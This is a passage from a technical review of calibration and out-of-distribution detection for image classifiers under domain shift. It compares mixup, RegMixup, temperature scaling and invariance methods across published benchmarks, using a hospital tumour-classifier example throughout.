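| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
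|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

(Label smoothing moves a fixed share of each label's probability from the true class to the others. The smaller $\alpha$ was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.)

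With the smaller $\alpha$, ECE fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, while accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.3 points. If the networks were overconfident, the higher accuracy could explain nearly all of the drop in ECE. With $\alpha = 1$, ECE was about two to four times as high as with ERM, because the networks had become underconfident. Across their wider experiments, Thulasidasan and colleagues found the lowest ECE with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

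They also tried blending the images but keeping the full label of the dominant one, and the calibration benefit disappeared. The softened labels therefore seem to lower ECE, which the extra variety of images doesn't do alone.

One of their experiments suggests that mixup can keep confidence in line with accuracy where temperature scaling can't. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images of STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. As the noise grew, ERM's confidence fell and then rose again, even as its accuracy dropped to chance. Temperature-scaled ERM lost confidence quickly, even when the noise was barely visible. Mixup's confidence fell gradually, much as its accuracy did. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one type of network, and random noise is very different from a change of hospital.

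### Mixup in a Gaussian model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, explain the effect with a simple model of the data. Two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common, and each input has $p$ features with a Gaussian distribution:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector $\theta^*$ points from the midpoint between the classes to the centre of class 1. A classifier estimates it from $n$ training examples and converts the result into a probability:

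$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \qquad\qquad P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

This formula would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta^*$. But the estimate contains noise in every feature, which makes $\hat\theta$ too long and the logits too extreme. With $\sigma = 1$ and large $n$ and $p$, an input to which the classifier gives the logit $z$ should have a logit of about $rz$, where

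$$r = \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2 + p/n}$$

Suppose $\|\theta^*\| = 1$ and there are as many features as training examples. Then $r = 1/2$, so the correct logits are half as large as the stated ones. A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, but the correct odds are 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

Mixup multiplies $\hat\theta$ by $1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$, apart from a term that becomes negligible. If $\lambda$ is drawn from Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$, this factor is $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is two-thirds, so the stated probability of 0.9 becomes 0.81, which is closer to 0.75.

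Multiplying the logits by two-thirds is the same as applying a temperature of 1.5, so in this model mixup is a form of temperature scaling in which $\alpha$ sets the temperature, with no check against validation data. Since $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is at most one quarter, the factor can't fall below one half, and mixup can't correct more overconfidence than a temperature of 2 would.

Zhang and colleagues' main theorems follow from comparing this factor with $r$. When $p/n$ is a moderate constant, ordinary training is overconfident, and mixup has lower ECE for some choice of Beta distribution. When $p/n$ is close to zero, $r$ is close to one and ordinary training is already nearly calibrated, so any fixed amount of mixup makes calibration worse. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if the classes are far enough apart, the benefit of adding a little mixup grows with $p/n$. In their experiments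 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup lowered ECE for large fully connected networks but could raise it for small ones.

Theorem 3.4 covers a shifted domain. Suppose the class centres in the target are at $\pm\theta'$ instead of $\pm\theta^*$. The correct logit is now about $r'z$, where

$$r' = \frac{\theta^{*\top}\theta'}{\|\theta^*\|^2 + p/n}$$

Mixup can lower ECE on the target if the classifier's logits are too extreme there, meaning $r' < 1$. The theorem guarantees this under the condition

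$$(\theta' - \theta^*)^\top\theta^* \le \frac{p}{2n}$$

The left side measures how far the class centres move apart along the true direction. The condition therefore limits only shifts that separate the classes further, which make the images easier to classify. Any shift that brings the classes closer together satisfies it, however large, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the condition as a limit on the size of the shift.

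Even a complete reversal of the classes, $\theta' = -\theta^*$, satisfies the condition. In the example with $r = 1/2$, predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 would then be right only 25% of the time. Mixup would lower their confidence to 0.81. This would reduce the ECE, as the theorem implies, but confidence would still be so far above accuracy that the change would not help a pathologist.

The theorem leaves out most of what matters for DG. It assumes one source domain, and it guarantees an improvement only for some choice of weights, which might not be the one a developer picks. In this model, mixup also changes the length of $\hat\theta$ but not its direction, so it relies on spurious features as much as ERM does. Finally, the theorem compares mixup with uncorrected ERM, which would give the same probabilities as mixup if it used a temperature of 1.5.

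### Underconfidence on source data

If mixup mainly lowers confidence, it should help networks that are very overconfident and harm those that are already well calibrated. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found this pattern. These are averages over several large networks, with ECE in percentage points:

| Dataset | ERM accuracy | ERM ECE | Mixup accuracy | Mixup ECE |
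|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 11.6 | 80.0% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 3.4 | 96.0% | 4.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 1.9 | 96.4% | 5.0 |
| Birds | 78.5% | 2.4 | 79.6% | 14.2 |
| Cars | 86.7% | 2.1 | 86.7% | 18.1 |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where ERM was worst calibrated. On Cars, the classification error rate was 13.3%, so overconfident bins can add at most 13.3 points to the calibration error of 18.1 points. Underconfident bins must account for at least the other 4.8 points, and probably far more.

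The results for Birds and Cars are the most relevant to DG, because those networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, as DomainBed's are. ERM was well calibrated on both datasets, and mixup made calibration much worse. Maroñas and colleagues reduced this miscalibration by adding a penalty on the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each batch. With this penalty, mixup's ECE was 5.0 on Birds and 2.8 on Cars, still above plain ERM's.

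Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with ensembles in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually lowers confidence because the networks disagree, and mixup lowers it further. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup made three types of ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated. On ImageNet, ECE rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 points.

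They proposed a correction called CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, it compares each class's average confidence with its accuracy on validation images, then applies mixup only to the overconfident classes. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, but for cars and ships in less than 10%. The next table shows results on CIFAR-100 for ensembles of four networks that share most of their weights. All of them also used AugMix in training, which combines random distortions of each image without changing its label.

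| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 83.6% | 3.0 | 67.1% | 7.1 |
| Mixup | 83.8% | 4.2 | 69.3% | 4.8 |
| CAMixup | 83.7% | 2.4 | 68.7% | 4.4 |

Mixup raised ECE on the ordinary test images but lowered it on the corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues explain that networks tend to become overconfident as images become less like the training data, so a bias towards low confidence does less harm on such images. Accuracy on the corrupted images also rose by 2.1 points, which could account for most of the 2.3-point fall in ECE.

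Ensembles and weight averaging are among the strongest approaches in DG, so a developer might well combine one of them with mixup. Wen and colleagues didn't test weight averaging. CAMixup may suit DG poorly because it turns mixup off for classes where the model is underconfident on source images, and the model may be overconfident on those classes in the target domain.

### After temperature scaling

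A fair comparison of mixup with ERM has to apply temperature scaling to both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, using four sizes of ResNet, four image datasets and three values of $\alpha$, for 48 comparisons in total. They fitted each temperature on validation images from the same dataset. Before scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than ERM in 29 comparisons. After scaling, its ECE was higher in 39, lower in seven (six of them on CIFAR-100) and tied in two.

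The counts make ERM's advantage sound larger than it was. Here are the results for a ResNet-50 with $\alpha = 1$, in percentage points of ECE:

| Dataset | ERM, before | Mixup, before | ERM, after | Mixup, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.67 | 13.7 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99 | 11.5 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 | 7.44 | 2.41 | 2.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 | 7.44 | 1.23 | 1.65 |

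Before temperature scaling, mixup and ERM differ by 5 to 13 points in ECE, and each is ahead on two datasets. After scaling, they differ by less than half a point. ECE can't easily measure differences this small, although ERM is ahead consistently enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. More importantly, mixup's large advantages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet disappear once ERM has a suitable temperature.

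Wang and colleagues then tested the parts of mixup separately. Blending only the labels raised post-scaling ECE by an average of 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the dataset. Blending only the images lowered it on three of the four datasets. This fits Thulasidasan and colleagues' experiment, in which only full mixup improved calibration. Softened labels lower confidence, which helps an overconfident network before scaling, but they also leave calibration errors that temperature scaling can't remove. One plausible reason is that they make confidence on easy and hard images more similar.

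Blending only the images lost most of the gain in accuracy, so Wang and colleagues developed a version of mixup that avoids soft labels. It mixes the same two images twice with different weights. If the network's outputs change linearly with the weight, the two mixed outputs give two equations that can be solved for the output for each original image. The network then trains on those outputs with the original hard labels. Their most accurate version beat ERM by 0.4 to 3.4 points on average, and its ECE after scaling was slightly lower than ERM's on all four datasets.

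*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also found that mixup can be worse than ERM after temperature scaling. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion for data in which the classes overlap, so that similar inputs can have different labels. A network that memorises its training labels can make near-certain predictions on ambiguous images as well as clear ones, and a single temperature can't lower its confidence on the ambiguous ones alone. In one test with 50% label noise, temperature-scaled ERM had an ECE of 0.55, compared with 0.18 for mixup.

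This could matter in pathology, where experts disagree about some slides. But the ERM baseline in that paper was unusually poor. Its ECE after scaling was 0.23 in a test without added label noise, while the highest ERM value in Wang and colleagues' experiments was 0.026. Mixup may have a real advantage with noisy labels, but the size of that advantage over a well-trained ERM model is uncertain.

### RegMixup

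Pinto and colleagues keep the ordinary loss and add the mixup loss to it:

$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr) + \eta\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $\eta$ is usually 1. The network now also trains on clean images, with labels that give one class probability 1, so it can be confident on clean images and uncertain on blends. This allows much stronger mixing. When Pinto and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by validation accuracy, they got 0.1 to 0.3 for mixup and 10 or 20 for RegMixup, so RegMixup's blends are close to half and half.

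They tested ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet on four shifted datasets. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a network misclassified them, ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. These tests are closer to DG than the tests on corrupted images, although the networks trained on a single source. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error (ECE with bins of equal size, in percentage points) before and after fitting a temperature on ordinary ImageNet images.

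| Test images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6%; 4.9 → 1.8 | 77.2%; 2.3 → 1.3 | 77.7%; 3.1 → 1.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.5%; 9.6 → 4.1 | 64.6%; 6.5 → 4.3 | 65.7%; 7.3 → 3.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.4%; 20.5 → 13.6 | 39.1%; 14.7 → 12.1 | 39.8%; 17.4 → 13.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.7%; 22.9 → 14.5 | 26.3%; 18.3 → 15.3 | 27.0%; 20.9 → 15.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.8%; 52.3 → 44.9 | 3.3%; 47.4 → 44.6 | 6.0%; 45.7 → 41.2 |

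Before temperature scaling, mixup is better calibrated than ERM on every dataset, by 3 to 6 points on the shifted ones. After scaling, the difference disappears on ImageNetV2 and almost disappears on ImageNet-A, and ERM is better calibrated by 0.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Mixup is still better calibrated by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, but it is also 2.6 points more accurate there. Temperature scaling, fitted without any shifted images, therefore improved ERM's calibration about as much as training with mixup did.

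RegMixup is the most accurate of the three on every dataset. After scaling, it is better calibrated than ERM on three of the four shifted datasets, but ImageNet-A is the only one where its calibration error falls by more than its accuracy rises. It's a good way to improve accuracy without the underconfidence of ordinary mixup, but these results provide little evidence that it separately improves calibration under shift.

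Temperature scaling can also make mixup's calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature for a ResNet-50 trained with mixup was 0.82, so scaling raised its confidence. Pinto and colleagues then tested the model on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. Scaling raised mixup's calibration error there from 7.7 to 10.6 points but lowered ERM's from 12.2 to 8.9. Unscaled mixup was the best calibrated of the four, because its underconfidence on source images partly offset the drop in accuracy. A developer could make ERM similarly underconfident by choosing a temperature somewhat above the one that fits the source data, but couldn't tell how far above without target labels.

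### Better ranking or just lower confidence?

Mixup can improve calibration without teaching a network to recognise its likely mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) tested mixup, label smoothing and other calibration methods. They did improve calibration, but they often made confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, including on ImageNet. If a user accepted only the most confident predictions, ordinary training gave the lowest error rate.

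Mixup has a similar problem with inputs from unseen classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, Pinto and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.0 for ERM, 87.5 for mixup and 96.7 for RegMixup. They attribute mixup's poor result to its high uncertainty on familiar images, which makes unfamiliar images harder to distinguish from them. Thulasidasan and colleagues had found a small advantage for mixup on a different pair of datasets (83.3 against 80.6).

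Most of this evidence suggests that mixup lowers a network's confidence overall but doesn't make that confidence better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. The main exceptions are the tests with random noise and with noisy labels. Mixup's low ECE on NICO++ in SubpopBench is inconclusive, because temperature scaling might have lowered ERM's ECE as much.

An experiment on DomainBed with both ordinary and cross-domain mixing could distinguish the two explanations. It would pair ERM and mixup models of similar target accuracy, then set each ERM model's temperature so that its average confidence on held-out source images matches its mixup partner's. If mixup only lowers confidence, the paired models should then have similar ECE, NLL and average confidence on the target. If mixup makes confidence respond to the shift, the mixup model's confidence should fall further than the ERM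 model's where accuracy drops.

For the tumour classifier, failure ranking would be the most informative result. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how ERM's predictions are ordered by confidence, so if mixup is better at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct predictions, at equal accuracy, the improvement must come from training. Adding a version that blends images but uses hard labels would show whether the soft labels are responsible.

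## Testing inputs from unseen classes

The fourth hospital will eventually give the tumour classifier a slide that shows neither a tumour nor normal tissue, such as a rare condition that none of the source hospitals had. The classifier will get it wrong because it can only answer "tumour" or "normal".

### Measuring detection instead of calibration

If every unseen-class input counts as a mistake, the correct confidence depends on how common such inputs are. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the known-class images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. If one in ten of the images at that confidence comes from an unseen class, only 81% of its predictions there are right. If three in ten do, 63% are right. Nobody knows this proportion before deployment, so no training method can target the correct confidence.

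Detection metrics avoid this problem by comparing a score $s(x)$, such as confidence, on inputs from known and unseen classes. AUROC is computed as for failure ranking, but with known-class and unseen-class inputs in place of right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't depend on how common unseen-class inputs are.

A hospital has to choose a threshold, so papers also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). They set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of known-class inputs score at least $\tau$, then count how many unseen-class inputs also get through:

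$$\mathrm{FPR95} = P(s_{\text{unseen}} \ge \tau) \quad \text{where} \quad P(s_{\text{known}} \ge \tau) = 0.95$$

A lower FPR95 is better, and a score that cannot distinguish known from unseen classes gives 95%. Some papers swap the positives and negatives. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats unseen-class inputs as the positives, so its false positives are known-class images that the detector rejects. The FPR95 values below all treat known-class inputs as the positives.

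### ImageNot

Many tests take the known classes from one dataset and the unseen ones from another, such as CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. A network can often tell these apart by the general look of the images. To avoid this, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, took both groups from ImageNet to build the ImageNot dataset for their test-bed, UIMNET. They computed the average features of each of the 1,000 classes with a pre-trained network, then merged similar classes step by step into a tree. The 266 classes on one side of the root became the known classes, and the first 266 on the other side became the unseen ones.

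All the images in ImageNot come from the same source, so style is of little help in telling unseen classes from known ones. But similar classes tend to be on the same side of the tree, so there are probably few hard cases, such as telling an unseen breed of dog from a known one. The tested networks started from random weights. A network pre-trained on ImageNet, like those in DomainBed, would already have learned the "unseen" classes.

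UIMNET includes eight algorithms:

- ERM, mixup, label smoothing and dropout that stays on at test time.
- MIMO, which trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time it gets several copies of the same image and averages its answers, so it acts like a small ensemble.
- Two methods that add an extra output to an ERM network and train it to match a fixed target on known classes. A poor match on a new image is a sign that the image is unfamiliar.
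- A radial basis function network, designed to give nearly uniform probabilities far from the training data. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz couldn't get it to perform competitively.

The six uncertainty measures are the largest class probability, the gap between the top two, the entropy of the probabilities ($-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$), the output's sensitivity to small changes in the image, the density of the features under a Gaussian model, and any measure specific to the algorithm. Entropy worked best. For ERM with a ResNet-50, it gave an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 82.2% for the gap and 54.5% for sensitivity.

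They tried five hyperparameter settings per algorithm on three splits of the data, and picked the setting with the lowest NLL on known-class validation images. The table shows results, in percent, with entropy as the uncertainty measure. "Caught" is the share of unseen-class images whose uncertainty is above a threshold that 95% of known-class validation images fall below. The last two columns show results with one change each, temperature scaling in the first and a smaller network in the second.

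| | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Caught, ResNet-50 | AUROC after temperature scaling | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 38.2 ± 1.2 | 86.4 | 81.1 |
| Mixup | 86.0 ± 0.8 | 36.4 ± 1.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| MIMO | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 40.3 ± 1.3 | 86.9 | 81.6 |
| Five ERM networks | 87.4 ± 0.1 | 37.5 ± 0.8 | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| Five mixup networks | 87.0 ± 0.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Five MIMO networks | 85.8 ± 0.3 | 33.6 ± 1.5 | 84.6 | 82.2 |

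Mixup scored 0.9 points lower than ERM, a gap about the size of the variation between splits and much smaller than the 8.5-point gap that Pinto and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The larger network helped far more than any algorithm, raising ERM's AUROC by 5.8 points and the share of unseen-class images it detected from 26% to 38%.

A detector with an AUROC of 87% can still miss many unseen-class images and raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images come from unseen classes. At this threshold, a single ERM network would flag only 38 of them, along with about 580 known-class images, so about 6% of its warnings would be correct.

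Belghazi and Lopez-Paz describe the effect of temperature scaling as neutral and marginal. The single-network results can't test this, because they seem to compare different networks before and after scaling. Mixup's accuracy with a ResNet-18 fell from 72.3% to 70.3%, and temperature scaling can't change accuracy. The ensembles allow a better comparison, since each uses all five settings and its accuracy stayed the same. Scaling lowered the AUROC of the ResNet-50 ensembles by 1.0 points for ERM and 1.8 for mixup. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommend either a calibrated ERM ensemble or a single MIMO network, but scaling also raised the ERM ensemble's average ECE on known classes slightly, from 3.0 to 3.4 points. On these numbers, it would be better to leave the ensemble unscaled.

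### Backgrounds without the object

ImageNot has only one domain, so it can't be used to test IRM. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) uses datasets with a known spurious feature and distinguishes two kinds of unseen-class input. A "spurious" input has a familiar background but no object from the known classes, such as a picture of water without a waterbird. A "non-spurious" input, such as a picture of a house number, has neither the background nor the object.

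They varied how often waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data. The spurious test images were scenes of land and water from another collection, and the non-spurious ones were house numbers and two sets of unrelated scenes. They trained a ResNet-18 with ERM and scored images with the energy score. This score is based on the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it keeps their overall size, which softmax discards. Results are percentages averaged over four runs.

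| Birds on their usual background | Spurious: FPR95 | Spurious: AUROC | Non-spurious: FPR95 | Non-spurious: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 88.5 | 19.2 | 92.8 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 81.0 | 37.4 | 92.5 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 79.8 | 51.3 | 86.8 |

Detection got worse as the background became more informative, although the standard deviations for spurious FPR95 are about 12 points. The networks relied on the background, classifying 94% of empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of empty land scenes as landbirds.

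In the first row, at 50%, the background carries no information about the bird, yet the network still failed to flag 60% of the empty scenes as out-of-distribution. Removing the spurious correlation would therefore leave most of the error.

On CelebA, the classes were grey and non-grey hair, and 83% of the grey-haired people in the training data were men. The spurious inputs were images of bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. FPR95 was 71.3% on these inputs and 13.9% on the non-spurious images.

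Scores based on the network's features rejected nearly all the non-spurious inputs. On Waterbirds at 70%, the Mahalanobis score, which measures an input's distance from each class's cluster of features, accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for confidence. But it still accepted 69.4% of the empty scenes, compared with 74.7% for confidence.

### Invariance training on the same inputs

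In an appendix, Ming and colleagues repeated the test on spurious inputs with five training methods designed to reduce reliance on the domain. They used IRM, GroupDRO, VREx (which they call REx), DANN and CDANN. DANN trains the features so that a second network can't predict which domain an image came from, and CDANN also takes the class into account. In the Waterbirds training images, 70% of birds were on their usual background. The ± values are standard deviations over four runs.

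| | CelebA FPR95 | CelebA AUROC | Waterbirds FPR95 | Waterbirds AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 ± 4.1 | 82.0 ± 2.6 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 81.0 ± 4.5 |
| IRM | 70.1 ± 3.7 | 82.7 ± 3.3 | 72.4 ± 13.3 | 81.3 ± 5.2 |
| GroupDRO | 68.8 ± 4.6 | 83.4 ± 3.1 | 70.8 ± 11.5 | 82.9 ± 4.6 |
| VREx | 72.4 ± 3.2 | 81.9 ± 3.2 | 73.8 ± 15.3 | 81.3 ± 5.0 |
| DANN | 70.0 ± 7.5 | 82.3 ± 9.9 | 72.8 ± 13.5 | 81.1 ± 6.2 |
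| CDANN | 69.9 ± 4.2 | 82.9 ± 4.6 | 72.4 ± 14.2 | 82.1 ± 3.5 |

Invariance training does better than ERM in nine of the ten comparisons, but the gains are small. IRM's AUROC is 0.6 points higher than ERM's on CelebA and 0.3 points higher on Waterbirds. The largest gain, 2.0 points for GroupDRO on Waterbirds, has a standard error of about 3.2. The consistent direction of the results is also weak evidence, because every method on a dataset is compared with the same four ERM runs, and one unlucky ERM run could make all the methods look better.

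Ming and colleagues explain the result with a linear Gaussian model like the one in Wald and colleagues' theorem. In domain $e$, the spurious features $z_e$ have mean $\mu_e$ for class 1 and $-\mu_e$ for the other class, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If there are no more source domains than spurious features, and the domain means are linearly independent, then some direction $\mathbf{p}$ satisfies

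$$\frac{\mathbf{p}^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every source domain } e$$

with the same positive $\beta$. The best weight on the combined feature $\mathbf{p}^\top z_e$ is then $2\beta$ in every source domain, so a classifier that uses it satisfies IRM's constraint. It can also have a lower source loss, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis.

Now take an unseen-class input whose other features say nothing about the label. If a share $\eta$ of the training data belongs to class 1, the classifier gives

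$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2\beta\,\mathbf{p}^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta})}}$$

This can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the background. In the earlier example, where a spurious feature $x$ gave log-odds of $2x$ at both hospitals, $\beta = 1$. If the classes are equally common, a slide showing some other condition with $x = 2$ would get a tumour probability of 0.98.

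A classifier that ignored the spurious features would give this slide a probability of exactly $\eta$. If the classes are equally common, that is 0.5, the maximum uncertainty for two classes. But if 90% of the training slides are normal, it would classify the slide as normal with a confidence of 0.9. Even the ideal invariant classifier can therefore be confident without evidence for either class. The calculation also assumes that the unseen object doesn't resemble either class, which may be false for an object such as a duck-shaped boat.

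### Why the two aims conflict

DG training rewards a network for giving the same output whichever domain an image comes from. But a detector can only flag an image from an unseen class if the network responds to it differently than to images from known classes. In principle, a network could be insensitive to differences between scanners and still respond differently to unfamiliar tissue. But the labels only distinguish tumour from normal tissue, so nothing in training favours keeping features that would reveal a third kind.

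*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that most current detectors use a network's predictions to signal a change of style, even though designers build networks and choose data augmentation to keep those predictions stable when an image shifts or changes style. The paper argues that developers should decide which of these two goals they want. It also argues that a supervised classifier's features and logits are often unsuitable for detecting new classes.

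The shape of the feature space may also matter. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) studies neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. Tight, well-separated clusters can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect because they leave more empty space between classes, but they discard variation that could be useful on new data. The paper reports that detection and generalisation are inversely related. It studies transfer to new tasks, so the same relationship may not hold for DG.

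Researchers also disagree about which shifted-domain inputs a detector should flag. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that in high-risk uses a model shouldn't try to generalise to all of them, because the shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. For example, a model should handle a slightly different stain but reject an image in which a pen mark covers the tissue. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a useful middle position called failure detection, in which the detector should accept a shifted-domain image if the classifier gets it right and reject it otherwise.

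### Testing both kinds of input together

In full-spectrum detection, a model must accept known classes in any style and reject unseen classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors with near-perfect results on a standard digit benchmark failed once the test included known classes in new styles. A score computed from the network's early layers also gave near-perfect results on the standard benchmark, though it responded only to style. Successful DG training could therefore make a model do badly on such a benchmark, because the model would ignore style.

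No model in these studies is clearly good at both classifying shifted images of known classes and detecting new classes. OpenOOD v1.5 added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the known classes, and found this "full-spectrum" setting a significant challenge for every current approach. *ImageNet-OOD* found that all the detectors it tested responded more strongly to corrupted and restyled images of known classes than to new classes. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes methods that mostly handle the two kinds of shift separately, and calls for a single framework. The closest evidence on DG methods comes from Dong, Li and colleagues' multimodal study, where higher accuracy sometimes came with worse detection of new classes.

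When accuracy drops on a new domain, confidence can't be both a calibrated probability and a good test of whether the class is known. For example, if a well-calibrated classifier is 95% accurate on photographs and 60% accurate on sketches, its average confidence has to fall to 0.6 on the sketches. Full-spectrum detection requires it to accept nearly all of those sketches, so the confidence threshold has to be low, and many images from unseen classes will pass it.

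*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) improves the test with a benchmark called ImageNet-FS-X, which splits ImageNet and its shifted versions by label. Known and unseen classes then appear in the same styles, so style alone can't separate them. The same idea would work for DG on PACS. A team could leave guitars out of training, hold out sketches as the target, and measure the AUROC for separating sketches of guitars from sketches of the six known classes. The network would also need to have been pre-trained on data without guitars.

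### Accuracy and detection

A DG method could improve full-spectrum detection just by making fewer mistakes. If $a$ is the accuracy on known-class images, the AUROC is exactly a weighted average of two others:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right vs unseen}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong vs unseen}}$$

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both parts for 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. The results below, in percent, are for confidence and two feature-based scores: KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers.

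| Score | Right vs wrong | Right vs unseen | Wrong vs unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

For confidence, the two parts differ by 23 points, so each extra point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points of AUROC if nothing else changes. DG methods that gain a point of accuracy over ERM would therefore barely affect detection through accuracy alone. A large drop in accuracy, from 76% to 40%, would lower AUROC from 85% to 77% if both parts stayed the same.

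However, higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC, averaged over 21 detectors, rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. They report that strong regularisation, including mixup, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so known and unseen classes overlapped more. The known-class images in these tests came from the training domain, so the results don't show what happens in a new one.

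Whether a training method seems to help can also depend on the detector. On the 200-class version of ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, RegMixup raised AUROC on the harder unseen classes from 83.3% to 84.1% when confidence was the score. With ASH, which removes and rescales some of the network's features before scoring, RegMixup lowered AUROC from 82.4% to 79.4%. A claim that a DG method improves detection therefore needs to be tested with more than one score.

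The table suggests that the pathologist could use two scores. Confidence is the best of the three at finding likely mistakes, but it often fails to distinguish them from unseen classes. GRAM separates unseen classes from right and wrong predictions equally well, but it can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong. A hospital could use confidence to choose which slides to recheck and a feature-based score to find slides from unseen classes. It would first have to check that the feature-based score doesn't flag every slide from its new scanner.

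## Selecting and recalibrating a model without target data

After training, a team must still choose which checkpoint to deploy and whether to recalibrate it. These choices can change ECE on an unseen domain by several points, as much as many DG methods do. The DG method IB-IRM, for example, had an average ECE 2.8 points lower than ERM's in Yoshida and Naganuma's experiments.

### Choosing a checkpoint by calibration alone

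In September 2026, Liu and colleagues used their 540 runs to compare rules for choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. The runs cover ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, VREx and CORAL on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, with checkpoints from step 0 to step 5,000. All the rules chose from the same checkpoints, so training can't explain the differences in their results.

On OfficeHome, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ECE on source validation images selected the untrained network in 94.4% of runs, and the average target accuracy was 2.6%. Choosing by class-wise error selected it in 95.6% of runs. An untrained network is almost perfectly calibrated because it guesses with near-uniform probabilities.

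NLL doesn't have this problem, because a network with uninformative predictions has a high NLL. A developer can also limit the choice to checkpoints with good accuracy, as Wald and colleagues proposed.

### Trading half a point of source accuracy

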